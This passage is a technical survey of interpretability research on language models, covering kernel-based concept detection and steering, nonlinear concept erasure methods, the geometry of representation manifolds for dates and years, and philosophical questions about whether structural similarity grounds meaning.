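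If f is linear, its gradient is w everywhere, M equals wwᵀ, and the top eigenvector is the linear probe's direction. If f is the exclusive-or of the first two of 100 units, f(z) = z₁z₂, its gradient is (z₂, z₁, 0, …, 0). Averaging over the four corners (±1, ±1) gives an M with ones in its first two diagonal entries and zeros everywhere else. The RFM recovers the right plane, but every direction in that plane has the same eigenvalue, and no threshold along any one of them separates the two classes. Keeping only one eigenvector loses the concept entirely if that eigenvector lies along either coordinate axis.

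Because the kernel now depends on the labels, the theory of learning curves for fixed kernels does not apply. For example, the same machine can learn modular addition, on which fixed kernels do badly. But the first fit must pick up some of the signal, or the gradients in step 2 will mostly reflect noise. These are also gradients of the probe's output with respect to the activations, so M describes the probe and not the language model's own computation.

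### Detecting concepts in language models

Radhakrishnan, Daniel Beaglehole, Enric Boix-Adserà and Mikhail Belkin tested RFMs on language models in a study published in *Science* in February 2026, after a first version in 2025. The training data for one concept, "conspiracy theorist", consisted of 100 prompts that clearly relate to conspiracies and 100 that do not, according to MIT News' *Exposing biases, moods, personalities, and abstract concepts hidden in large language models*.

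The detection method extracts directions at every block of the model, projects each text's activations onto them, and feeds the results from all blocks to a second predictor. Either stage can use an RFM or a linear method. On FAVA, a benchmark for detecting made-up information, the method outperformed LLM-Check, an earlier method designed for that task.

The team also tested detectors on AgentHarm (harmful requests), ToxicChat (toxic messages) and TruthGen (untruthful answers). The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B as F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and penalise both missed cases and false alarms:

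| Detector | AgentHarm | ToxicChat | TruthGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| All blocks: RFM, then RFM | 0.689 | 0.722 | 0.870 |
| All blocks: RFM, then linear regression | 0.815 | 0.645 | 0.890 |
| All blocks: linear regression, then RFM | 0.747 | 0.729 | 0.866 |
| All blocks: linear regression twice | 0.798 | 0.687 | 0.884 |
| All blocks: logistic regression twice | 0.720 | 0.682 | 0.874 |
| Best single block: RFM | 0.814 | 0.566 | 0.881 |
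| Best single block: linear regression | 0.783 | 0.648 | 0.887 |
| Asking the model itself | 0.575 | 0.426 | 0.845 |

No combination was best in all nine cases (three models on each of these three benchmarks). Among detectors that used all blocks, the best one with an RFM beat the best purely linear one in six cases, never by more than about 0.04. This comparison slightly favours RFMs, because three of the five combinations contain one. On ToxicChat, linear regression on the best single block beat the RFM in all three models.

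Reading the activations at all made a larger difference than the choice of kernel, which refined a method that already worked well with linear probes. With Llama-3.1-8B, the best detectors beat the model's own judgement by 0.24 on AgentHarm and 0.30 on ToxicChat.

### Steering with the directions

Steering adds a multiple of a concept's direction to the activations while the model writes. The *Science* study tried this for 512 concepts in five groups: fears, moods, kinds of expert, fondness for particular places, and personas. For example, when the researchers strengthened "conspiracy theorist" and asked about the "Blue Marble" photograph of Earth from Apollo 17, the model answered as a conspiracy theorist would.

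RFMs had a clearer advantage on some steering tasks. The team asked models to restate Python programs while steering the models towards JavaScript, and another language model rated the results. RFM directions did best overall, followed by linear and logistic regression, while principal component analysis produced no valid translation. The researchers ran 15 of the top-rated programs, and 14 passed at least five test cases. All five methods had similar ratings for translation into Mandarin, German and Spanish.

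RFMs can also learn from graded labels. The team trained one on the star ratings of appliance reviews and used the direction it learned to steer a model's reviews to intermediate ratings as well as extreme ones. Linear regression can also use graded labels, but logistic regression and methods that compare two groups of prompts cannot use them directly.

Two later papers suggest that other choices matter more than the type of probe. Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, compared three sources of directions on 11 tasks, such as step-by-step reasoning and translation. They first added each direction with the same strength everywhere. They then computed the strength from the current activation, using a second vector for each block that they had trained on ten example responses per task. The table shows average accuracy with fixed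 strength, followed by accuracy with adaptive strength:

| Source of the direction | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-70B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RFM | 51.3 → 58.9 | 73.8 → 83.6 | 74.4 → 88.0 | 65.1 → 86.5 |
| Logistic regression | 55.1 → 58.9 | 74.3 → 81.6 | 76.3 → 83.6 | 66.3 → 80.2 |
| Difference of class means | 46.8 → 58.6 | 75.9 → 77.5 | 74.6 → 87.2 | 69.0 → 82.2 |

RFM directions came last on three of the four models with fixed strength, but with adaptive strength they came first on three and tied for first on the fourth. Each average is over 550 test prompts, so gaps of one or two points may be due to chance. Adapting the strength usually improved accuracy more than any change of probe did.

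Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026), in *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, varied which token's activations they used for training. Every prompt to Llama-3.1-8B ends with the same few formatting tokens. An RFM trained on the model's activations at one of these tokens steered it successfully for 75% of the fears and 73% of the moods, while an RFM trained at another token succeeded for 10% of the fears and 99% of the moods. Averaged over the five groups of concepts, success ranged from 27% to 61% depending on the token. Linear methods showed a similar pattern.

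Their remedy uses attention, the mechanism by which a token draws information from earlier ones. Half of the training prompts begin with a phrase that evokes the concept, such as an instruction to play someone who is afraid of marriage. At each block, the method selects the token that attends most to this phrase. Choosing tokens this way raised average success to 78%. The method then replaces the yes-or-no label with the amount of attention, since the phrase affects some prompts much more than others. With these graded labels, RFM directions steered more than 90% of the 512 concepts. An attempt to find or steer a concept may therefore fail because of a poor choice of token, even when the concept is present.

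### Erasing a concept inside an RKHS

Concept erasure changes activations so that a classifier can no longer predict a concept from them, while preserving as much other information as possible. Researchers use it to remove sensitive attributes such as gender, and sometimes to locate a concept by finding which part of the activations they must remove to erase it.

Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022), in *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, started from a linear game between two players. The eraser chooses a unit vector w and removes the part of each activation vector xₙ that lies along it, using the projection P = I − wwᵀ. The predictor then chooses weights θ to recover the labels yₙ from what remains. With ℓ as the prediction error, the game is

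max over w, min over θ, of Σₙ ℓ(yₙ, θ·Pxₙ).

The kernel version replaces xₙ with its feature vector Φ(xₙ), so the eraser removes a direction in the RKHS, which can correspond to a curved pattern in the original activations. By an argument like the proof of the representer theorem, both players need only weighted sums of the training inputs' features, so the game depends on the inputs only through the kernel.

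Ravfogel and colleagues put the cost of evaluating their exact formula at order N⁴ for N examples, which is impractical for more than a few hundred. They therefore use the Nyström approximation, which describes each input by its similarity to L chosen inputs, called landmarks. Let K_L be the landmarks' Gram matrix and k_L(x) the list of kernel values between x and each landmark. The approximate features are

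Φ̃(x) = K_L^(−1/2) k_L(x).

The inner product Φ̃(x)·Φ̃(x′) equals k(x, x′) exactly if either input is a landmark, and approximates it otherwise. The method keeps only the part of each feature vector that lies in the span of the landmarks' features. With L = 1,024, the eraser only has to find a direction in 1,024 dimensions, even if the kernel has infinitely many features. In the paper, the eraser can also use weighted averages of projections during training, because these form a convex set, which is easier to search.

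### Getting back to activation space

The game produces erased feature vectors, but later layers and ordinary classifiers take activation vectors as input. Finding an activation vector with a given feature vector is called the pre-image problem, and it may have no solution. For example, the squared kernel (x·x′)² gives each of the four corners the features (1, x₁x₂, x₁x₂, 1), and erasing exclusive-or leaves (1, 0, 0, 1). No point (x₁, x₂) has these features, because x₁² and x₂² would both have to be 1 while x₁x₂ was 0.

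Ravfogel and colleagues train a small neural network g to find an approximate pre-image, by minimising

‖PΦ̃(x) − Φ̃(g(x))‖² + ‖(I − P)Φ̃(g(x))‖².

The first term is small when the features of g(x) match the erased features, and the second is small when the features of g(x) have no component along the erased direction.

In the example, this loss is lowest at the points (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). The squared kernel gives (1, 0) and (−1, 0) identical features. A network could therefore send every input with one label to (1, 0) and every input with the other label to (−1, 0) without increasing the loss. A linear probe would then find the concept, but the squared kernel could not detect it.

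### Protection against one kernel does not transfer

The main experiment removed gender from GloVe word vectors, using words labelled as male-biased or female-biased. Before erasure, every kernel predicted the label with more than 99% accuracy. The table shows average accuracy after erasure, when guessing would give about 50%. The second column uses the eraser's kernel with the same settings. The other columns use fixed classifiers, whose settings differ from the eraser's when both use the same type of nonlinear kernel.

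| Kernel used to erase | Same kernel | Polynomial | Gaussian | Laplace | Linear | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial | 59% | 98% | 96% | 93% | 55% | 97% |
| Gaussian | 69% | 98% | 96% | 93% | 59% | 97% |
| Laplace | 75% | 98% | 96% | 94% | 61% | 97% |
| Linear | 54% | 98% | 96% | 93% | 54% | 97% |
| Equal mixture of kernels | 49% | 98% | 96% | 94% | 58% | 97% |

Erasure worked fairly well against a classifier with the same kernel, but changing only a polynomial kernel's settings raised accuracy from 59% to 98%. A neural network with one hidden layer always recovered gender with 97% accuracy. According to the paper's introduction, a kernel classifier exceeds 99% after linear erasure, slightly above the averages in the row for the linear kernel. Ravfogel and colleagues tested whether any single kernel captures all the information about gender and found none that does.

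Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) explain in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* that removing a direction in an RKHS protects only against classifiers that are linear in that space. On the four corners, for example, the kernel (x·x′ + 1)² has x₁, x₂ and x₁x₂ among its features. If an eraser removes x₁x₂, no linear readout of the remaining features can compute exclusive-or, but any classifier that can multiply the remaining x₁ and x₂ recovers the concept perfectly.

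Erasure did little damage to other information in these tests. The correlation between the word vectors' similarities and human ratings was 0.400 before erasure and between 0.387 and 0.396 afterwards. In a separate test on activations from the language model BERT, erasure with a Gaussian kernel reduced the accuracy of predicting a person's profession from 76.9% to 74.2%.

The choice of kernel also made little difference to scores on a test of stereotyped associations, which measures whether male names lie closer than female names to scientific words. The score fell from 1.56 to about 0.74 for every kernel, including the linear one. A method can thus weaken a measurable bias while leaving gender almost fully recoverable.

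### Methods that aim for independence

An edit hides a concept from every possible classifier only if the edited activations Z are statistically independent of the concept. This can require removing other information too. For example, when the four corners are equally likely, x₁ and x₂ are each independent of the product x₁x₂, which represents exclusive-or, but together they determine it. An edit that erases exclusive-or can therefore keep either coordinate but not both.

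An earlier method, KRaM, applies a kernel to the labels. As *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* sets out its objective, KRaM maximises

R(Z | K) − λ|R(Z) − b|, with R(Z | K) = ½ log₂ det(I + (d/(Nε²)) · ZZᵀ ⊙ K).

In the notation of *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026), Z has one row of d activations for each of N inputs, K holds the similarities between the inputs' labels, ⊙ multiplies matrices entry by entry, and ε sets a scale. R(Z) is R(Z | K) without K, and measures how much space the activations fill. If K is 1 for equal labels and 0 otherwise, R(Z | K) grows as inputs with the same label spread out. The second term keeps the total volume close to a target b, so the classes have to overlap. However, these volumes depend only on variances and covariances around zero, which can be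 the same for two classes with different shapes.

*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) still called the problem largely open. Its method learns projections that make the classes' distributions match. Akbari and colleagues measured how much of a concept earlier methods, including KRaM, left behind when hiding gender in biographies and race in two sets of tweets. Across these three tasks, the best earlier method left the concept 8 to 14 percentage points more predictable than chance.

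Obliviator tries to remove a concept by minimising the HSIC between the edited activations and the concept. It uses kernels for which a population HSIC of zero implies independence. To preserve other information, it also rewards a high HSIC between the edited activations and the original ones and, if available, the labels of a task that the edited activations should still support. It alternates between training an encoder on this objective and solving an eigenvalue problem to find functions of the activations that correlate with the useful information but not with the concept.

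Obliviator brought the accuracy of several nonlinear classifiers close to chance on all three tasks. With DeepSeek-LLM-7B and profession labels available during erasure, hiding gender reduced profession accuracy only mildly. The reduction was considerably larger with BERT. Akbari and colleagues infer that the trade-off depends partly on how each model entangles gender and profession, and not only on how the two are related in the world.

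A low HSIC in a finite sample still doesn't prove independence. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) also point out in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* that if the width of a Gaussian kernel is fixed, multiplying all activations by a tiny constant brings HSIC close to zero without removing any information. For the same reason, a high HSIC with the original activations is an unreliable sign that the information in them survives.

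Simai and colleagues therefore use HSIC only to remove the concept. An encoder turns the activations X into Z, and a decoder reconstructs X from Z and the concept label C. The training loss is the squared reconstruction error plus a multiple of HSIC(Z, C). If reconstruction is perfect and Z is independent of C, then no function of X that is independent of C retains more information about X than Z does.

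The four corners show how this works. With Z = x₁ and C = x₁x₂, the decoder recovers the second coordinate as x₁C. Z therefore contains one of the two bits in X, which is the most it can contain without revealing C. The table compares the method with Obliviator on profession accuracy, at about the same remaining accuracy for gender:

| Model | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy, Simai and colleagues | Profession accuracy, Obliviator |
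|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | about 56% | 74% | 56–61% |
| GPT-2 | about 58% | 70% | 56–65% |
| DeepSeek-LLM-7B | about 57% | 76% | 50–70% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | about 63% | 81% | 66–74% |

The new method did better on all four models without using profession labels during erasure. Simai and colleagues describe 56% as approximately chance, so gender was still partly recoverable from Llama-3.2-1B in this comparison.

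The guarantee also assumes that everything worth keeping is independent of the concept, but profession is not independent of gender. In a simulation, Simai and colleagues gradually increased the concept's dependence on one of three hidden coordinates. At every strength of dependence, a neural network could predict the concept from Z no better than chance. The two unrelated coordinates remained almost perfectly recoverable, while the related one gradually disappeared as the dependence grew.

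In *MANCE*, Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026) try to limit such damage by keeping edited activations close to natural ones. They train a neural network classifier to predict the concept and compute its gradient at each activation vector. They apply principal component analysis to the nearest natural activation vectors to estimate the directions in which these vary, and move each activation only along those directions. Each step is limited to a fraction of the average distance to these neighbours. They train a new classifier every eight rounds, because removing the most obvious signal can expose another.

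The method was tested in 119 settings with text and images, including 13 language models. A version that first removes differences between the classes' means and covariances outperformed Obliviator under the same limits on damage to other concepts. However, these results are empirical, and the method is not guaranteed to work against unseen classifiers.

### Does the model use what a probe finds?

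A probe may extract a concept from a model's activations even if the model never does so itself. As a control, Hsu and colleagues projected activations onto a random direction at each block and trained a one-variable classifier on the result. Averaged over 11 concepts, its accuracy at the best block was between 85% and 96%, depending on the model, compared with 98% to 99% for RFM directions. Some random directions do well by chance, and choosing the best of many blocks selects for them. Averaged over all blocks, accuracy was only 66% to 68% for random directions, compared with 93% to 97% for RFM directions. An accuracy of 90% at the best block alone is therefore weak evidence that a direction has any special role.

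Steering is better evidence because it changes the model's output, but it has a similar problem. With adaptive strength, random directions averaged 46% to 72% steering accuracy and were competitive with RFM directions on six of the 11 tasks. With fixed strength, they rarely worked. An intervention's success can therefore depend more on its timing and strength than on its direction. Conversely, directions that Hsu and colleagues obtained by fine-tuning steered the models well but detected concepts only slightly better than random directions did.

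Even when detection and steering are linear, they can require different directions. Suppose two classes have means at (0, 0) and (1, 0), and activations in both classes vary mostly along the diagonal (1, 1). The best linear detector uses roughly the direction (1, −1), where this variation cancels out. Turning a typical member of the first class into a typical member of the second requires adding (1, 0), which is about 45 degrees from the detector's direction. According to the *Science* study, nobody has explained why the same directions so often work for both purposes in language models.

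Most erasure experiments also do not show whether a model uses a concept, because they edit stored activations and then train new classifiers on them. To test this, researchers have to put the edited activations back into the model and see how its output changes. Avitan and colleagues note that Obliviator's output may have a different number of dimensions from the original layer, in which case it cannot be put back directly.

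Simai and colleagues put edited activations back into a language model, Qwen2.5-7B, to make its text less toxic. At similar relevance to the prompt, their nonlinear method reduced average toxicity from 0.163 to 0.074, and adding a fixed vector reduced it to 0.076. They edited only the final layer's activations, just before the model converts them into token scores, so the experiment does not show whether earlier layers use the concept of toxicity.

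## Does closeness in a representation reflect closeness in meaning?

In many language models, the activations for the twelve months lie roughly on a circle in calendar order, and those for the years of the twentieth century lie along a curve. A theory from 2025 gives conditions under which distances along these curves match distances between the months or years themselves, and dates and years fit it fairly well under a suitable measure of distance. Work from 2026 traces the shapes to regularities in text. But a kernel records only relations among inputs, not what the points stand for or whether the model uses those relations, so these findings do not establish that distance in such a layer measures difference in meaning.

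### Features as metric spaces

Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, define a feature as a metric space, which is a set Z of values with a distance d(z, z′) between any two. For dates, Z is a circle of 365 days and d is the number of days between two dates, counted the shorter way round the circle, so 31 December and 1 January are one day apart. For years, Z is a line and d is the difference in years.

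They assume that an activation vector is a sum of contributions from the features in the input. Each contribution is a positive strength times a unit vector φ(z), whose direction depends on the feature's value z. The directions for all values of z form the feature's representation manifold. The theory depends on two hypotheses about φ.

The first is that φ is continuous and one-to-one. If Z is closed and bounded, the inverse of φ is also continuous, so the manifold has the same topology as the feature. A line becomes a curve without gaps or crossings, and a cycle becomes a closed loop. This does not constrain lengths, and continuity rules out nothing for a finite set such as the seven weekdays.

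The second hypothesis concerns lengths. For values closer together than some threshold, cosine similarity depends only on their distance:

φ(z)·φ(z′) = g(d(z, z′)²),

where g has two continuous derivatives and g′(0) is negative. Similarity therefore falls as nearby values move apart. The hypothesis does not restrict the similarity of distant values.

### Why path lengths are preserved

Because φ(z) and φ(z′) have length 1 and g(0) = 1, the squared distance between them is

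‖φ(z) − φ(z′)‖² = 2 − 2φ(z)·φ(z′) = 2[g(0) − g(d²)].

Expanding g around zero shows that the squared distance in the layer is −2g′(0)d² plus a remainder of order d⁴. For small d, the distance is therefore √(−2g′(0)) · d, with an error of at most Cd² for some constant C.

Now take a path of length L through the feature's values and cut it into n steps of length L/n. The errors add up to at most n · C(L/n)² = CL²/n, which vanishes as n grows. The length of the corresponding path on the manifold is therefore exactly

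√(−2g′(0)) · L.

The factor is the same for every path, so the shortest path between two values corresponds to the shortest path along the manifold. A researcher can recover the feature's distances from the layer, up to the choice of unit, without knowing g.

Straight-line distances do not have this property. Give each month an angle z, with 30 degrees between neighbours, and let

φ(z) = (cos z, sin z, cos 2z, sin 2z)/√2.

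The similarity of two months separated by an angle d is (cos d + cos 2d)/2, which is about 1 − 1.25d² for small d. The straight-line distance between nearby months is therefore about √2.5 ≈ 1.58 times d, so paths around the loop are 1.58 times as long as on a circle of radius 1. January has a similarity of 0 with both March and July, so both are equally far from it in a straight line, although July is three times as far along the loop. If a layer has this shape, a table of cosine similarities is misleading about distant pairs even when the theory holds perfectly.

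### Why the curves bend through extra dimensions

The cosine similarities k(z, z′) = φ(z)·φ(z′) form a kernel on the feature's values. The kernel's RKHS consists of all functions w·φ(z), which are the functions of z that a linear readout can compute from the manifold. A readout from the whole layer also picks up other features, but only slightly if the features' subspaces are nearly perpendicular and few of the other features are present at once.

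The shape of the curve thus determines which distinctions later layers can make with one weighted sum. On a plain circle, the available functions are a·cos z + b·sin z plus an offset. A threshold on such a function can separate summer from winter, but not June and December, the months with a solstice, from the other ten. June and December lie opposite each other, as do March and September, so both pairs have the centre of the circle as their midpoint. Any such function therefore has the same average over each pair, so it cannot be above the threshold for June and December and below it for March and September.

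Adding the coordinates cos 2z and sin 2z solves the problem. The function cos 2(z − z_June) equals 1 for June and December and at most ½ for every other month. The loop now bends through four dimensions, although a single number still specifies the month. Modell and colleagues make the same argument for an interval. Reading off z itself requires only an arc in two dimensions, while making every polynomial up to degree p linearly readable takes p + 2 dimensions, one of which keeps the vectors at length 1. Their working hypothesis is that networks bend their manifolds to make more functions linearly readable.

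### Tests on colours, dates and years

For colours and dates, Modell and colleagues used an OpenAI text-embedding model, which turns a text into a vector of 3,072 numbers. They gave it the 365 dates of the year and sentences that each contained one of many English colour names. To study the representation of years, they took activations from the seventh layer of GPT-2 small and used a sparse autoencoder to isolate the part that encodes the year. They estimated distance along each manifold by linking every point to its nearest neighbours and measuring the shortest route between points through these links.

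The dates formed a loop, and so did the colours, in the order of the colour wheel. The years formed a winding curve. When the researchers ranked the years by distance from 1900 along the curve, the Spearman rank correlation with the true order was above 0.99, and Kendall's rank correlation, a stricter measure, was 0.97. This supports the first hypothesis.

The results for lengths were more mixed. For dates, distance along the manifold correlated at 0.97 with the number of days between them. For colours, Modell and colleagues call a match with distance in hue only weakly plausible. For years, distance along the manifold did not match the difference in years, because the curve stretched out recent years. When they used log(2019 − year) instead, where 2019 is the year of GPT-2's release, the correlation was 0.99. On this scale, the step from 1998 to 1999 is nearly six times as long as the step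 from 1900 to 1901.

The logarithmic scale is plausible, since people write more about recent years and draw finer distinctions among them. But the researchers chose it after the simpler scale failed, which weakens the test. For any smooth curve that does not cross itself, path lengths match automatically if the distance between two values is defined as the length of curve between them. So the theorem is informative only to the extent that the distance d is chosen independently of the curve. The rank correlation doesn't help, because every increasing scale gives the same ranks.

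The text embeddings matched simple distances only after projection onto a few principal components, and the discarded components often had clear structure too. Modell and colleagues think the model's similarities are much richer than the simple metrics they tested. They also warn that a single false link between neighbours can create a shortcut that ruins the estimated distances.

### A derivation from language statistics

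Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain where such shapes could come from. They begin with word embedding models such as word2vec, which learn one vector per word from counts of which words occur near each other. If P_ij is the probability that words i and j occur together, and P_i and P_j are their separate probabilities, then the table that matters is

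M_ij = (P_ij − P_iP_j) / [½(P_ij + P_iP_j)].

Each entry of M is 0 if two words occur together as often as chance predicts and 1 if they occur together three times as often. Earlier work had shown that these models learn the leading eigenvectors of M, each scaled by the square root of its eigenvalue. If the word vectors have enough dimensions and M has no negative eigenvalues, their Gram matrix is M, so the kernel is a table of co-occurrence statistics.

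The central assumption is translation symmetry, which means that how strongly two months are associated in text depends only on how far apart they are. April and May, for example, are as strongly associated as October and November. Each row of the table is then a shifted copy of the row above. The eigenvectors of any such table are sines and cosines, in pairs that complete one cycle per year, two cycles per year and so on. The first pair traces a circle, and the others add ripples to it.

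In Wikipedia, co-occurrence fell off with distance roughly as exp(−d/σ). For a cycle of length 2 with many evenly spaced words, the amplitude of the nth pair is then proportional to 1/√(1 + σ²π²n²). If σ is large, the second pair has about a quarter of the variance of the first. A readout can still pick out the solstice months, but it needs about twice the weight that it would if both pairs had the same variance. Years have a first and a last member, so their frequencies are not whole numbers and the curve is open.

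These formulas matched word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and the internal representations of language models. They also explain why linear probes can easily recover dates and places, since a linear scale can be written as a sum of waves. For a timeline, the squared error of the best readout from the first r components falls roughly as 1/r.

The months still formed a circle after all co-occurrences between them were removed from the Wikipedia table. 1,000-dimensional vectors trained on a vocabulary of 25,000 words kept the months in order, leaving aside "May", which has other meanings. The remaining information came from seasonal words. For instance, "ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and the reverse holds for "beach". A handful of strongly seasonal words were enough to restore the order, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

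The two theories are not fully compatible. If similarity falls as exp(−d/σ), the squared distance between nearby unit vectors is about 2d/σ, so it is proportional to d rather than d². Halving every step then multiplies the total length by √2, so the path has no finite length and the second hypothesis of Modell and colleagues fails. Keeping a finite number of frequencies removes the problem, because a finite sum of cosines is smooth. This may be one reason path lengths matched only after projection onto a few components.

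Karkada and colleagues proved their results for word embeddings, not for transformers, which adapt a word's representation to its context. In a language model, for example, the arrangement of the months' representations became more circular from layer to layer when the prompt made clear that "May" meant the month. Still, if simple text statistics largely determine the geometry, models trained on similar text should develop similar shapes, which would help explain the agreement between different models.

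### Probing for manifolds

An ordinary linear probe tests one function that the researcher has chosen, such as the year. Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, lets the probe choose the function as well. The method assumes that an activation vector is x = φ(z) + η, where η is everything else in the input and is independent of z. It has two stages:

1. Find the function f(z), with mean 0 and variance 1, that a linear readout w·x + b predicts best. Then find the next best function uncorrelated with the first, and so on. A penalty on curvature keeps the functions smooth.
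2. For each function fₖ, find the direction uₖ along which the activations change with it. The estimated manifold is φ(z) = Σₖ uₖfₖ(z).

With unlimited data, the first-stage functions span the space of functions that a linear readout can compute from φ, apart from constants. The method therefore estimates the RKHS of the manifold's kernel directly.

Modell applied it to the middle layer of Llama 2-7b, using 29,503 songs, films and books released between 1950 and 2020 and 17,381 places in the United States. Half of each dataset served as a test set. The most predictable function of time was almost exactly the year. For places, the most predictable function was easier to predict than latitude or longitude, so the layer encoded that function more precisely than the coordinates a researcher would naturally test.

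After a rotation that makes each function zero over most of its range, the first five functions of time roughly picked out decades, and many of the 32 functions of place picked out single states. The readouts explained between 34% and 44% of the variance of the decade functions on test data, so the separation is far from clean. The independence assumption is also doubtful, because styles and artists change from decade to decade. A readout that responds to disco would look like a readout for the 1970s.

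Steering showed that the model can use the manifold. Modell added a large multiple of φ(z) for a target year z to the activation at the end of a work's title, then asked the model for the release date. At the best layers, this raised the probability of answers within two years of the target. The effect varied a lot with the target year, dropped sharply after layer 15 and was gone by layer 20.

### Which point is January?

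Suppose that twelve months lie on a perfect circle at equal distances. The kernel for months i and j is

Kᵢⱼ = cos(2π(i − j)/12).

Moving every month one place forward leaves the table unchanged, because i − j stays the same. Reversing the order also leaves it unchanged, because an angle and its negative have the same cosine. Combining these moves gives 12 rotations, including the one that moves nothing, and 12 reflections. No other rearrangement preserves the table, since each month must keep the same two nearest neighbours. Therefore 24 assignments of names to points give the same table, and the table doesn't determine which point is January or in which direction time runs.

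Ripples do not help identify which point is which month, because any kernel that depends only on the separation between months has the same 24 symmetries. Karkada and colleagues note that, under their assumption, shifting or reflecting the coordinates leaves the text statistics unchanged. The symmetry that produces the circle therefore also makes its points interchangeable.

In practice, the researcher can label a row of the table "January" because they know which prompt produced it. The network can distinguish the months without the table, since January and July have different activation vectors and later weights can treat them differently. Rotating all the activations leaves the kernel unchanged, but the model may produce the wrong month if the later weights stay the same.

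Circles in real representations are uneven, and an uneven similarity table may have no symmetries. One could then identify the January row by matching the whole table with a second one whose rows have names, but this leaves open how the rows of the second table got their meaning. Similarities alone also do not determine whether a table describes months, the hours on a clock face or the twelve notes of the musical scale, because all three form cycles of twelve.

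### Second-order isomorphism and Newman's objection

In 1970, the psychologists Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman argued that mental representations need only preserve the relations among the things they represent, so a representation of a square need not itself be square. They called this correspondence between relations among representations and relations among things second-order isomorphism. When they asked people to judge how similar the shapes of American states were, judgements made from the names alone agreed closely with judgements made from drawn outlines. Representational similarity analysis applies the same idea to brains and networks.

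Philosophers had already found a difficulty with this idea. In the 1920s, Bertrand Russell held that science tells us only about the structure of the physical world, meaning the pattern of relations among its parts. The mathematician Max Newman replied in 1928 that this amounts to almost nothing, because for any structure we choose, any collection with enough members has some relation with that structure. For example, twelve teaspoons have the same structure as the months of the year if we number them and call two spoons "adjacent" when their numbers are consecutive, counting 12 as next to 1.

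*Structural Similarities Between Language Models and Neural Response Measurements* (2023) argues that Newman's objection applies only to the claim that *some* relation has the right structure. If the relation is fixed in advance, it may fail to match, so a match is informative. Newman himself had suggested a remedy of this kind. For a layer kernel, the relation is the dot product of activations, which need not follow the calendar.

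This reply is weaker the more freedom the researcher has in choosing a projection. The average activations for the seven weekdays are seven points in thousands of dimensions. If they are linearly independent, a linear map can send them to any seven positions in the plane, including a perfect circle with the days in any order, so finding a projection in which the weekdays form a circle is trivial. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) avoids this freedom by computing the shortest closed tour through the seven points, using ordinary distance in the full space. In every case the tour followed the order of the week, which only one of the 360 possible tours does.

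A fixed relation makes the match informative, but months, hours and musical notes could still match the same table. A representation's structure is therefore not enough to determine what it is about. The two main candidates for what else is needed are its causes and its use.

On the causal view, an internal state represents coconuts because coconuts regularly cause it. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller used this idea against language models in 2020, imagining an octopus that taps an undersea cable and learns to imitate the messages of two English speakers. The octopus has never encountered a coconut, so it seems unable to refer to one, however well it continues the conversation. Words may link a language model to things indirectly, but the link is loose because people often write about things that are absent, false or fictional.

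### Agreement with human judgements

Researchers often support a claim about meaning by showing that similarities between a model's representations correlate with human similarity judgements. Iwan Williams discusses an example involving colour in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025). Mostafa Abdou and colleagues (2021) compared three language models' activations for colour words with a standard colour coordinate system, in which distance approximates how different two colours look to people. The match was modest but statistically significant, even though the models were trained only on text.

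Such a correlation between two tables shows that colours which look alike to people tend to have similar activations. It does not show that the model treats these colours as alike, because the model may not use the similarities between their activations, just as it may not use a concept that a probe finds.

The measure can also miss changes that matter. For example, erasing gender from word vectors hardly changed their correlation with human ratings of word similarity, even though linear classifiers could no longer recover gender well. The correlation averages over many pairs of words, so it depends little on any single concept.

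Even a strong correlation has more than one explanation. People use "turquoise" and "navy" in patterns that reflect how the colours look, so a model that tracked only those patterns would match human vision as a side effect. *The World Inside Neural Networks*, an essay by Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability methods, takes the more optimistic view that networks come to mirror the structure of the world because their training data come from the world. The results of Karkada and colleagues are compatible with both readings, since the seasons shape the text, which in turn shapes the vectors.

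### Does the model use the geometry?

Iwan Williams agrees with Newman that structural matches are easy to find, and concludes that a match counts as representation only if the system exploits it. This requires that later processing be sensitive to the internal relations, and that the system's success depend on how well those relations match the thing represented. His main example is place cells in the rat brain. Cells for neighbouring places tend to be active together, and some theories of navigation hold that rats find short routes by following these links between cells.

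Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) provide evidence on the first condition for weekdays and months in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*. They asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. They then fitted one curve through the average activations for each answer at layer 28 of 32, and another through the model's output probabilities. Distances along the two curves correlated at 0.99 for weekdays and 0.89 for months, while straight-line distances between activations gave only 0.89 and 0.53. Moving the activation along the curve shifted the answer through the days in order, whereas moving it in a straight line made the answer jump between days that are not neighbours.

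However, layer 28 is close to the output, so its activations already largely determine the answer and a match there is less surprising. When Gupta and colleagues moved along the ring at layer 2, the model's behaviour changed in steps, with little change near each weekday. They also tested whether points between two days have a meaning, such as time of day. Later hours did shift an activation towards the next day, but by at most 6.3 degrees, compared with 44 to 60 degrees between neighbouring days. Irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts about as large as the later hours did.

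A more direct test was a steering experiment with prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the weekday's activation halfway towards a neighbouring day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large move in a direction outside the ring changed it by one to two hours. The model therefore encodes the time of day, but not in the position between two weekdays. Uncertainty between two days moved activations towards the centre of the ring rather than around it, so it did not fill the gaps between days either.

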